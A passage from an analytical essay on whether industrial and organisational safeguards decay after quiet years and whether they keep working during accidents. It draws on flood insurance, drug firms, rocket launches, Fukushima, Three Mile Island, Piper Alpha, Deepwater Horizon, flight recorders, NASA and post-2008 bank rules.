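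Nine dry years give these homeowners little reason to relax, because most communities have decades of flood records. Each dry year is some evidence of lower risk, but neither nine of them nor one more flood should change anyone's estimate much. Suppose a homeowner estimates the yearly risk by dividing recorded floods by years on record. With 50 years of records, one extra flood adds 1/50, or 2 percentage points. Nine years later, it still adds 1/59, or 1.7 points. About 85 per cent of the increase should therefore remain, whereas Gallagher could detect none. He ran a fuller version of this calculation with flood records going back to 1958, and it did not reproduce the pattern.

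The decline makes more sense if homeowners give recent floods too much weight, or know only about the floods since they moved in. The second explanation applies Kletz's argument about staff turnover to towns, and the evidence for it is mixed. Purchases fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from counties with few.

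Insurance is an imperfect stand-in for a safeguard because it pays for damage without preventing it, and evidence about households may not apply to chemical companies. The speed of the decline also varies. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied one large storm and found that the rise in insurance purchases vanished after three years inside the official flood zone but persisted in the area around it. Perhaps people outside the zone learned for the first time that the water could reach them, while those inside were only reminded of it.

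### Drug companies after a serious error

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler looked for a similar pattern in companies. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), they studied all the firms that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004, including those with clean records. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro reports that there were 146 firms and that 33 per cent of them had a serious drug error in that period.

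After an error, drug firms applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The effect on safety then weakened, and other activities took over until they led to another error. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) contrasts this cycle with earlier research, which held that organisations either learn from their mistakes or don't. Polidoro describes the fall in patent applications as significant but doesn't give its size or say how long the safety effect took to fade.

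Patents and trials measure where a firm directs its effort, not how safe its drugs are. A firm that had found the cause of its error and finished the work would also cut back its extra testing, without being careless. Polidoro thinks complacency is the most common reason for forgetting, ahead of staff turnover, reorganisation and new leadership. He may be right, but counts of patents and trials can't distinguish between these causes. Eight years is also a short time to watch a firm learn, forget and fail again.

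Polidoro concludes from the cycle that a period without serious errors "is not justification for weakening focus on safety", as quoted in Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* This is too strong as a general rule, because quiet years can be good evidence for relaxing a safeguard when something else explains them. He also considers it unrealistic for a firm to give equal attention to safety and its other goals. If he is right, that is hard to reconcile with the view of high-reliability researchers, who thought that the best organisations give priority to both safety and performance.

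### Rocket launches, and a statistical trap

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) tried to measure how fast organisations lose knowledge. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Their model estimated each launch's chance of failure from the organisation's past record and allowed the value of past experience to shrink with time. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail again. After a year, organisations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success.

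If the estimates were sound and the same share of knowledge disappeared every year, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years and more than two-thirds in ten, and knowledge from a success would halve in under eight months.

However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) lists the launch study among several that used a seriously flawed method, which relates the outcome of each attempt to the running totals of earlier successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder tried the method on random data, in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1 per cent chance of failure whatever had happened before, and it still detected learning. In one set of random data, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, more than the entire risk.

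This happens because, when attempts are grouped by the number of past failures, every group except possibly the last ends with a failure, when the total of past successes is at its highest. For example, the attempts made after exactly one failure are a run of successes that ends with the second failure. Past successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. But the true risk never changes, so the fitted model offsets this apparent rise with an apparent protective effect from past failures. Random data then look like data from an organisation that learns from its failures and grows complacent with success.

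A second problem is that running totals wander instead of settling around a fixed value, which makes the usual significance tests unreliable. In Bennett and Snyder's random data, results that should appear by chance 5 per cent of the time appeared closer to half the time.

Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the launch study, and they accept that additional controls might weaken or remove the flaw. They then used a different method to study how the outcome of one liver transplant affected the next few, and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. In some versions of the analysis, one failure made another more likely.

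The 89 per cent figure is therefore doubtful, because the launch organisations may not have learned from their failures and so may have had no such knowledge to lose. Outside safety, Watkins's *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies* re-examined data on land-based weapon systems and did not confirm that knowledge depreciates.

### Drug plants between inspections

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug plants around the world, and its records cover ordinary plants as well as notorious ones. In *Decay, shock, and renewal* (2012), Gopesh Anand, John Gray and Enno Siemsen used these records to measure how well plants followed the routines that maintain product quality. They found a widespread tendency for adherence to decay, though the amount differed significantly between plants. An inspection halted the decay. The University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational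 routines to falter is widespread but fixable* adds that mergers appeared to make the decay worse, while a takeover by a healthier company could help.

Anand, Gray and Siemsen's *Erratum* corrected the sign of one estimate in the original article. The estimate comes from a model that uses the logarithm of the time since the last inspection. In that model, going from one year to two without an inspection counts as much as going from two years to four, so any decay is fastest at the start.

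Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring safeguards directly, but it counts time from the last inspection rather than the last accident. The results suggest that routines weaken when nobody checks them, which could happen just as easily in the year after a disaster. The FDA also may not choose its inspection dates at random. If it waits longer to inspect plants it trusts, the long gaps will be mostly at good plants, and the true rate of decay will be faster than the estimate.

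### Attention, knowledge and equipment

Attention, knowledge and equipment deteriorate for different reasons, and different things restore them, so these results don't support a general law that organisations forget.

| What fades | When the clock starts | What restores it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | At the last accident | Another accident, or news of one | Good for households, weaker for companies |
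| Knowledge | When people learned it | Training, or a written reason for the rule | Doubtful |
| Equipment and routines | At the last test or inspection | Another check, and repairs | Good for routines, but none of these studies tested equipment |

Memory of an accident and the condition of safeguards can decline separately. A crew may remember the last explosion vividly and still have a relief valve that has been stuck for months. At another plant, everyone may have forgotten the last explosion, but the valve works because a computer schedules its tests.

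The evidence of fading attention mainly supports the view that people learn the wrong lesson from uneventful years. Cost is a poor explanation for the flood results, because the price of insurance hardly changed and homeowners dropped their policies much faster than the flood record justified. Cost better explains the drug company results, because safety competes with new products there. The launch figures would support Kletz's account of forgetting only if they hold up against Bennett and Snyder's criticism.

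Equipment is different because a valve corrodes at the same rate whether the last explosion was one year ago or twenty. But how often a crew tests and repairs it can change, depending on money and time. That dependence fits the cost and workload view most directly, although managers who have stopped worrying about explosions may also cut the maintenance budget.

The inspection study is the best evidence here that decay can be prevented. Adherence stopped falling when an inspector came, and it fell much less at some plants than at others. Anand thinks companies could do more of this checking themselves, which may be true, but the study shows only the effect of outside inspectors.

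### Records that could settle the question

A regulator could do much to answer this question with records that well-run plants should already keep. It would choose plants regardless of their accident history and collect the result of every proof test, as recorded before any repair. It would also need each plant's number of overdue tests, maintenance budget, staff turnover rate, and dates of inspections and accidents.

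The regulator should look at the share of tests that find a fault, not the number of faults found per year. In the earlier example of standby equipment, testing every four years instead of every year left the number found per year unchanged, but would raise the share from 2 per cent to about 8 per cent.

If that share rises after budget cuts, regardless of how recent the last accident was, cost is probably to blame. If it rises with the years since an accident even where budgets and workloads hold steady, false confidence is more likely, or forgetting if the rise is concentrated in plants with high turnover. If it stays flat at plants that inspectors visit often and rises elsewhere, frequent inspection can prevent the decay. Testing the view that relaxation is often justified also requires data on how often each safeguard had to act, because that view is about whether the safeguard was worth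 its cost.

This research could use tests of safety devices instead of waiting for accidents. If the share of failed tests doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, a regulator would need about 1,140 tests from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Twelve plants that each test 100 devices annually would supply that many in a year. Detecting a doubling in the accident rate, from one to two per thousand plants a year, would take about 23,500 years of plant operation in each period. Devices at the same plant share a crew and a budget, so the regulator would need more than 1,140 tests per period, but probably still far fewer years of plant operation than accident counts would require.

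Barkett and colleagues suggest studying AI companies' written safety policies in a similar way. Researchers would record whether each revision made a policy stricter or more permissive, then check whether the changes followed new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization. Companies publish many of these policies, so the work could start now. It would detect when written policies were relaxed but could miss safeguards that weakened without a change to the policy.

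## Do monitors and isolation keep working during an accident?

A proof test shows whether a device works under normal conditions. Accidents bring floods, explosions and power cuts that routine tests don't reproduce, so a monitor can pass every test for years and still fail in the first minutes of a disaster. The best-documented failures have four causes. Some monitors lost a shared power supply, some went off scale or misled the people reading them, some were in the path of an explosion, and some had alarms that staff had already switched off. These examples all come from famous disasters, so they can't be used to estimate how often monitors fail.

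### Fukushima Daiichi and the loss of power

When one of the largest earthquakes on record struck Japan at 2.46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on the north-east coast, were running, and they shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, but its emergency diesel generators started as they should. The instruments still worked. According to TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, the 24 people in the control room for Units 1 and 2 waited for the shaking to stop and then began normal shutdown procedures, reading the panels and reporting to the shift supervisor.

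The monitors and isolation at Fukushima Daiichi did not survive the tsunami. The plant had little notice, according to the timeline in the National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014). The official estimate of the wave's height was 3 metres at 2.49, 6 metres at 3.15 and more than 10 metres at 3.30, about six minutes before the main wave arrived. At 3.37 Unit 1 lost its alternating current, which came from the generators and powered the pumps. Nine minutes later it lost its direct current, which came from batteries and powered the instruments.

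Seawater had flooded generators, batteries and distribution panels together. The control rooms lost their lights, readouts and controls, and staff had to collect batteries from vehicles and wire them to the instruments they most needed. Unit 3's batteries and panels stayed dry, so it kept direct current, and therefore its instruments, for a while. Because it faced the same earthquake and wave, it offers a fairly clean comparison with the units that lost direct current.

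Gauges were not always accurate after power was restored. That evening, a gauge in Unit 1 came back on and showed water above the top of the fuel, although later analysis indicated that the fuel was already uncovered. The gauge worked by comparing the water in the reactor with a reference column of water. Heat had boiled away part of that column, so the gauge read too high.

Monitoring outside the plant failed too. Fukushima Prefecture ran 24 posts to measure radiation around its nuclear plants, and all but one stopped reporting. The tsunami washed a few away, and others lost power or their communication lines. The automatic data link from the plant to the government also failed, so officials trying to predict where the fallout would go did not know how much radioactive material the reactors were releasing.

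Staff did what they could to replace the failed equipment. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter from the government-appointed inquiry, describes how staff in the plant's emergency centre wrote readings from the control rooms on whiteboards and announced them over a microphone. A teleconference system that still worked carried the announcements to TEPCO's headquarters. TEPCO recounts that after the emergency broadcasting equipment broke down partway through an evacuation message, a manager and his staff ran around the site with loudspeakers.

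The water would have ruined the batteries even if they had been in perfect condition. As with Bhopal's water curtain, the problem was in the original design, and stricter maintenance would not have fixed it.

### Common-cause failure

When several safeguards fail at once because of something they share, engineers call it a common-cause failure. It can make a backup much less useful than it seems.

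Suppose that a plant has two monitors and that each fails on 1 per cent of the occasions when it has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 of those occasions, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a dead power supply. That cause alone knocks out the pair on 0.1 per cent of occasions. The remaining 0.9 per cent of failures are still independent, so the total is

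0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 925

A modest amount of sharing has made the pair nearly 11 times more likely to fail. Adding a third monitor on the same supply barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too.

| Share of failures in common | Two monitors all fail | Three monitors all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
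| 10 per cent | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |

If a tenth of failures are common to both monitors, a plant would gain far more by giving the second monitor its own supply than by buying a third monitor.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they average over all the occasions when the monitors have to work, and the accident itself can be a shared cause of failure. Suppose one serious accident in ten cuts the power to every monitor in the plant. All the monitors will then fail in at least one serious accident in ten, however many there are and however good each one is. If crews always ran proof tests with the power on, they would miss this problem and still find that each monitor fails 1 per cent of the time.

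### Three Mile Island and instruments that misled

On 28 March 1979 the control room at Three Mile Island had power, but some of its instruments misled the operators. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened as designed when the pressure rose, then stuck open. A light on the panel went off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The 1979 President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light going off meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes before anyone stopped the leak.

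An accurate gauge also misled the operators. It showed the water level in the pressurizer, the tank with the stuck valve at its top. While the valve stayed open, that level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that if they had not reduced the flow, the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve.

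In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling as the level rose. The reactor escaped serious damage because it was at only 9 per cent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that made both reactors, another at the Tennessee Valley Authority and an official at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, raised the problem before the accident, but nobody passed a warning on to the companies running the plants.

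The alarms were of little help. More than 100 went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. The firm that designed the plant had recognised this danger but never resolved it. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit, even on good days, so operators could hardly treat a lit alarm as a sign of a new problem. The Commission's staff and NRC inspectors also found many instruments out of calibration. This was ordinary decay, but recalibrating them would not have changed what the valve's light measured.

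Some instruments went off scale because their designers had chosen ranges for normal operation. Bhopal's pressure gauge had the same limitation. An off-scale reading shows only that the true value is at least that high, but people easily mistake it for a measurement. At Chernobyl in April 1986, the dosimeters available to staff in the first hours could show no more than 1,000 microroentgens a second, or 3.6 roentgens an hour. The needles reached the maximum, and managers reported 3.6 as the radiation level. The true level was thousands of times higher in places near the reactor.

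Three Mile Island's containment worked much better than its control room. About 7.5 million curies of radioactive iodine stayed in the reactor's cooling system and another 10.6 million stayed in water inside the containment building, while between 13 and 17 curies reached the environment. The building also withstood a hydrogen burn that raised the pressure inside by 28 pounds per square inch. Its designers had not expected that much hydrogen that early, so the building survived partly because it had strength to spare and partly by luck.

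The charcoal filters that should have caught iodine in two neighbouring buildings, however, worked poorly, apparently because earlier misuse had used up some of their capacity. The NRC had never required a test for one set of filters and had waived the required test for the other. By waiving that test, it relaxed its own requirement and missed decay that testing might have found.

### Piper Alpha and monitors in the path of the explosion

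On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 165 of the people aboard and two rescuers. The first explosion wrecked the control room, where the crew should have directed the emergency response.

Steve Rae, who survived the Piper Alpha disaster, told a National Academies workshop that the platform's operator, Occidental, installed a gas compression module beside the control room and living quarters in 1980. The company assumed the existing firewall would still be enough, but firewalls are designed to resist heat rather than blast. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), on the later Deepwater Horizon disaster, cites research for the Piper Alpha inquiry on fire-rated walls of a standard marine type. Depending on their design, these walls might withstand about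 0.1 bar of blast pressure, while burning gas from a blowout typically produces 0.2 to 0.4 bar.

By 1988 the wall had become inadequate because the hazard behind it had changed. The wall itself may have been as strong as when it was new, and inspecting it alone would not have revealed the change.

The platform's diesel fire pumps did not need its electricity supply. They could start automatically, but the crew had switched them to manual because the pumps could have sucked divers toward their water intakes. FABIG's *Piper Alpha*, a summary from an industry group on fire and blast, calls this a fairly common practice on similar platforms. But the Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the official inquiry considered the practice unique to Piper Alpha, and that it continued despite a recommendation to change it.

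The precaution had a real purpose, but it greatly reduced protection. According to FABIG, divers were in the water up to half the time. If the automatic start was switched off during every dive, the pumps could have been unable to start by themselves for up to half the year. No schedule of proof tests could have compensated for that. In the earlier example of standby equipment, yearly tests kept the average chance of failure at 1 per cent, and here a routine setting could have raised it to 50 per cent. Keeping the pumps on automatic except when divers were close to an intake would have considerably reduced the conflict between protecting divers and keeping the pumps ready.

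With the pumps on manual and the control room destroyed, someone had to go to the pumps to start them. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* points out that the routes to them had no fire protection. Electric cables also ran through the most exposed parts of the platform without adequate duplication, and the power failed early, cutting off lights and communications. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer who analysed the disaster in 1993, wrote that the system "was technically decapitated". Automatic pumps might not have saved the platform, because the blast could have damaged whatever they depended on, but nobody would have had to go through the fire to start them.

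Isolation failed because the crews of other platforms, which were connected to Piper Alpha by pipeline, did not feel entitled to stop production without instructions from shore. Their production kept feeding the fire, although the valves that could have cut off much of the fuel were presumably working.

### Deepwater Horizon and the alarms that did not sound

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig owned by Transocean and working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas surged up from the well and exploded, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. The rig's gas detectors set off alarms on the bridge, in the engine control room and at the driller's station, but a person had to sound the general alarm to warn everyone else.

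Some of the detectors may not have set off any alarm. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the crew kept the system "inhibited" so that false alarms would not wake people at night. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reported his claim that this had gone on for a year. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's account of his testimony, an inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel but did not trigger an alarm.

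Transocean disputed this in a statement carried in Stabroek News' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), saying that the general alarm's set-up was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice, and that the individual alarms worked and the bridge watched them. It also released part of an April inspection that found no inhibited detectors except units being serviced, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, a maritime trade article, argues that inhibiting an alarm on this system switched off only the automatic responses, and that the watch on the bridge would still have heard it.

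The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Both sides agree that the general alarm did not sound automatically, so people asleep depended on someone awake to warn them. They still disagree about whether individual detectors were also silent. Transocean's assurance on that point deserves some suspicion, because an audit for BP in September 2009 had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The fire and gas panel in the drillers' cabin was also showing faults that made it inoperable, and the drillers on duty had not noticed. However, the crew may have repaired all this by April.

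Enough of the detectors worked that night. Several gas alarms reached the bridge, and procedure required the crew to sound the general alarm once two detectors had gone off, but nobody sounded it. Nobody shut down the engines either, although gas was heading for their air intakes and was likely to ignite in an engine room. The Coast Guard found that the crew had neither training nor written guidance on when to use the emergency shutdown. Better detectors would have added little in this case, because the existing ones had already warned the crew.

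An automatic shutdown would have removed that step, but a false alarm could then have stopped the engines. The rig had no anchors and relied on its engines to stay over the well, so without them it could have drifted while still attached. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the decision to a person, provided that the person knows when to make it.

Other bypasses were harder to justify. The rig had a system that cut off electrical power if the ventilation keeping gas out of an enclosed space failed. The chief electronics technician heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran that way. Nobody seems to have treated this as abnormal, which is close to what Vaughan described at NASA.

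Shared weaknesses caused the rest of the damage. The Deepwater Horizon's six main generators had separate engine rooms, as the international code required, but their air inlets were close enough together for one gas cloud to threaten all six. The second explosion cut off all main power, and the chief engineer could not start the standby generator. Every fire pump was electric, so the crew stood ready at the fire station but had no water to fight the fire. Piper Alpha, by contrast, had diesel pumps that needed someone to start them.

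The system for isolating the rig from the well also failed. A supervisor pressed the control for the emergency disconnect, which should have sealed the well and released the rig. The panel lit up as though the command had worked, but he determined that the signal had never left the panel. A critical panel at Three Mile Island had also shown an instruction as if it were a result, more than thirty years earlier.

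But the rig had backup batteries designed to run critical systems for at least 18 hours in a power cut. After the explosions, the fire and gas panel on the bridge, the public address system and the radio all worked. The crew could still hear alarms, speak to one another and call a supply vessel alongside, which sent out a boat to pick people up. All 115 survivors reached that vessel. The Coast Guard had no evidence of whether roughly half of the batteries worked, and survivors complained about poor emergency lighting, though the lighting in the living quarters did not run on them.

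### Whether the record survives

A monitor that helps nobody during an accident can still help investigators afterwards. Three Mile Island's alarm printer fell far behind events and then jammed, losing some of the data. A much better record survived because the reactor's manufacturer had installed a temporary data recorder when the plant started up and never removed it. The NRC did not require one.

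Airliners carry two recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. Both keep their memory in a case built to survive a crash and fire. But the recorders need electricity, and the cockpit recorder can hold only a limited amount of sound. Two recent flights lost important recordings in opposite ways.

On 29 December 2024 Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, flew into a flock of ducks while approaching Muan in South Korea. It landed with its wheels up, ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. The Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025) states that the flight data and cockpit voice recorders both stopped at 08:58:50, when the aircraft was at 498 feet. The pilots made their distress call six seconds later, and the aircraft crashed at 09:02:57. Investigators therefore have no recording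 of the last 4 minutes and 7 seconds, including the turn back toward the runway and whatever the pilots said about the landing gear.

AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* describes a complete loss of electrical power as a prominent theory for why both recorders stopped, but the cause is not settled. Sing Tao Headline's *Jeju Air disaster* (2026, in Chinese) reported interim findings, released by a South Korean lawmaker, that the recorders picked up the bird strike 24 seconds before they stopped, and that the crew shut down one engine while the other kept running until the crash. The running engine does not rule out a power loss, because a damaged engine may turn too slowly for its generator to work.

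The gap makes a bitter dispute harder to resolve. The investigators had planned to announce that the pilots shut down the less damaged engine, but cancelled the announcement after protests from bereaved families and other pilots. As of late August 2026, nobody had announced a formal cause, according to the Associated Press' *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). Other evidence survived that did not depend on the aircraft's power supply, including air traffic control data, feathers in both engines and security camera footage of the aircraft close to the birds.

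The other flight was Alaska Airlines 1282. On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9, minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely and nobody died. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound. It worked during the flight but kept running after landing, and because nobody cut its power in time, it recorded over the whole emergency.

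Jeju's recorders lost power, while Alaska's kept running and recorded over earlier sound, so the two flights need different remedies. For lost power, American rules require airliners built since April 2010 to have a backup that runs the voice recorder for about ten minutes after its normal supply fails. That would have covered Jeju's missing four minutes of sound, though not the flight data. The Jeju aircraft predated the rule, having gone to its first owner, Ryanair, in September 2009. Longer recordings reduce the risk of overwriting. Europe has required 25 hours on newly built large airliners since the early 2020s. In May 2024 the US Congress ordered the same for American airliners, including those already in service, which have until May 2030 to comply.

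Both rules show that a better safeguard spreads slowly when it applies first to new equipment. An airliner can fly for 25 years or more, so a rule limited to new aircraft doesn't cover the whole fleet until the older ones retire. Congress shortened that wait for the longer-recording requirement, but the American rule on backup power still excludes older aircraft.

### Designing monitors for the accident

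The nuclear industry's main answer came after Three Mile Island. In December 1980 the NRC revised Regulatory Guide 1.97, its guidance on the instruments that operators need during and after an accident. The guide calls for the readings that operators need to decide what to do, and for readings that show whether the fuel is still being cooled, whether the barriers around it are holding, which systems are running and how much radiation is escaping. For the most important readings, a plant should have duplicate channels with standby power. Instrument ranges should also extend well past normal operation. A pressure gauge for the containment building, for instance, should read to at least three times the building's design pressure.

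A sensor with enough range is still useless if the accident destroys it. In equipment qualification, engineers test for this by artificially aging a sample of the device, exposing it to the radiation, heat and steam it might face in an accident, and checking that it still works. American rules have required this for important electrical equipment in nuclear plants since 1983.

Offshore engineers do something similar for whole systems, called survivability analysis. They list the systems that people would rely on in an emergency and estimate the fire or blast that each would face. A system passes if it would last long enough, would fail in a safe position, or has a backup elsewhere. Applied to Piper Alpha, this analysis would have raised questions about the control room's position and the unprotected routes to the pumps. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* says the disaster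 helped bring in Britain's 1992 regulations, which required each operator to present a safety case for its installation.

Rigs like the Deepwater Horizon came under an international code with much weaker requirements. The 1989 version, which applied to that rig, gave no guidance on whether gas detectors should survive an accident. The 2009 version, for rigs built from 2012, requires engineers to check blast protection where living quarters, corridors, stairways or control stations are next to a hazardous area. The Coast Guard objected that this leaves out fire pumps and emergency generators in machinery spaces, which had mattered a great deal in the 2010 accident. It also recommended at least one fire pump that does not need electricity.

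The evidence that such measures work is uneven, because most equipment built for a severe accident never goes through one. Flight recorders have the best record, since crashes test them. Even the Jeju recorders, which stopped early, survived an explosion and fire with all the data they had stored before stopping. The Deepwater Horizon's batteries are also evidence in favour, as are the instruments in Fukushima's Unit 3, which kept working while the unit had direct current.

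The nuclear standards have been tested less, because no American reactor has melted down since the NRC revised its guide. Fukushima exposed a weakness in the general approach. A sensor that can withstand radiation and steam still gives no reading without power, and duplicate channels fail together if water reaches both sets of batteries. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to install more reliable water-level gauges, with an alternative source of power, on their spent-fuel pools. This addresses the shared cause of failure directly, but only for the water level in those pools.

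A plant could look for other shared causes of failure by deliberately switching off a power supply and seeing what stops working. This would reveal causes that testing monitors one at a time cannot, but it has to be done when the plant can safely do without whatever fails. On the night of the accident, the crew at Chernobyl was running a test of this general kind to find out whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running through a power cut.

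## Do the safeguards added after an accident last?

After disasters, governments and industries improve their instruments and also create offices, laws and boards to guard against the next one. These can lose their funding, powers or members over time. Four American reforms have fared very differently: NASA's safety office, the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, a board that investigated cyberattacks, and the nuclear industry's own inspectorate.

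### NASA's safety office after Challenger

The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster recommended a safety office at NASA's headquarters with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created the office in July 1986. But according to *Report Volume I* (2003) of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the next shuttle disaster, the office never got direct authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and depended on the programmes for money.

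*Space Program Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the centres' safety offices were not entirely independent, because 90 per cent of their budget that year came from activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended separate funding, but NASA had still not introduced this by 2003, so a programme with less money could buy less safety checking.

These weaknesses were there from the start, so they don't count as decay, but other protections did weaken. In early 1991, less than three years after shuttles resumed flying, NASA set out to cut the shuttle budget by 3 to 5 per cent a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traces this decision to a belief that the agency had overreacted to Challenger and built up too many layers of inspection. Over the following decade the shuttle programme lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power and much of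 its workforce.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA staff at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

Most of these people did not work in safety, but the Board found that NASA had also eliminated safety posts and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. By 2003 the manager of the shuttle programme had one safety staff member. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety, and ran a pre-launch review in which he had to assess his own work.

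In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended a smaller safety organisation. An advisory panel that Congress had created after a fatal fire in 1967 replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA followed Kraft's advice. In 1996 it also moved management of the shuttle from headquarters back to Johnson Space Center, reversing a reform made after the Challenger accident. The head of the shuttle programme at headquarters resigned over the move.

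GAO's *Space Shuttle*, an outside audit from 1996, was more favourable. It reported that NASA had built an open culture in which people could raise safety concerns, although some staff worried about the coming cuts. But a 1999 review team found that NASA was using past success to justify more risk, which fits the view that uneventful years teach the wrong lesson. The team also found that the desire to save money was eroding NASA's control of risk, which fits the view that cost pressure weakens safeguards. NASA stopped cutting the shuttle workforce in December 1999.

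### Foam strikes as routine

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven people aboard died.

The original design rules did not allow the space shuttle's external tank to shed any debris. The shuttle's heat shield only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-gram paper clip dropped from 80 centimetres. But on the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles.

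The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off one ramp, near the struts that joined the shuttle to its tank, on at least six earlier flights. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the problem, but there is no record that it corrected the foam. In 1992 one office classified the damage as an "accepted flight risk" while another held that it was not a safety issue. NASA did not notice two further losses, in 1992 and 1994, until the Board had it search its old pictures.

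In October 2002 a piece of foam hit a space shuttle booster. NASA's imaging specialists wanted to class this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required the agency to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers ordered a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

The Board concluded that NASA had come to treat foam loss as normal, as it had once done with O-ring damage. Vaughan was one of the experts the Board consulted, so its conclusion is not fully independent support for her theory. But the evidence that the classifications changed comes from NASA's own records and doesn't depend on her theory.

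NASA had also flown 87 times without a loss since Challenger. By the earlier 95 per cent calculation, that record was compatible with a risk of 3.4 per cent per flight, or one loss in 30 flights. Kraft's committee had even fewer flights to judge from when it called the shuttle mature.

Steven Wallace, a member of the Board, said "It didn't get fixed last time," as quoted in Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003). The Board recommended a technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, that alone could waive technical requirements, an arrangement close to SUBSAFE's. According to BTW Media, NASA created independent engineering capacity, and an outside group judged that it had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank.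 The Space Review points out that NASA launched despite knowing this piece was a risk.

A commentary on SpaceRef makes the opposite complaint, that NASA endorsed the Board's recommendations before weighing them against other risks it already knew about. The headquarters safety office continued under a new name after the shuttle's last flight in 2011.

### Bank rules after 2008

In 2010 Congress imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They had to hold more capital to absorb losses, keep more cash or easily sold assets to meet withdrawals, and undergo tests of how they would cope with a crisis. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, decide which rules to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The eight largest and most interconnected banks remained under strict rules. Congress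 relaxed the rules openly and by vote, after the kind of calm that Aizenman's model predicts will reduce regulation.

Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the looser rules, failed on 10 March 2023. It held many bonds bought when interest rates were low, and bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond paying 1.5 per cent a year, for example, loses about 24 per cent of its market value if the market rate rises to 4.5 per cent. A bank can wait for such a bond to pay out in full unless its depositors want their money first. Many of this bank's deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, so depositors had good reason to withdraw them quickly.

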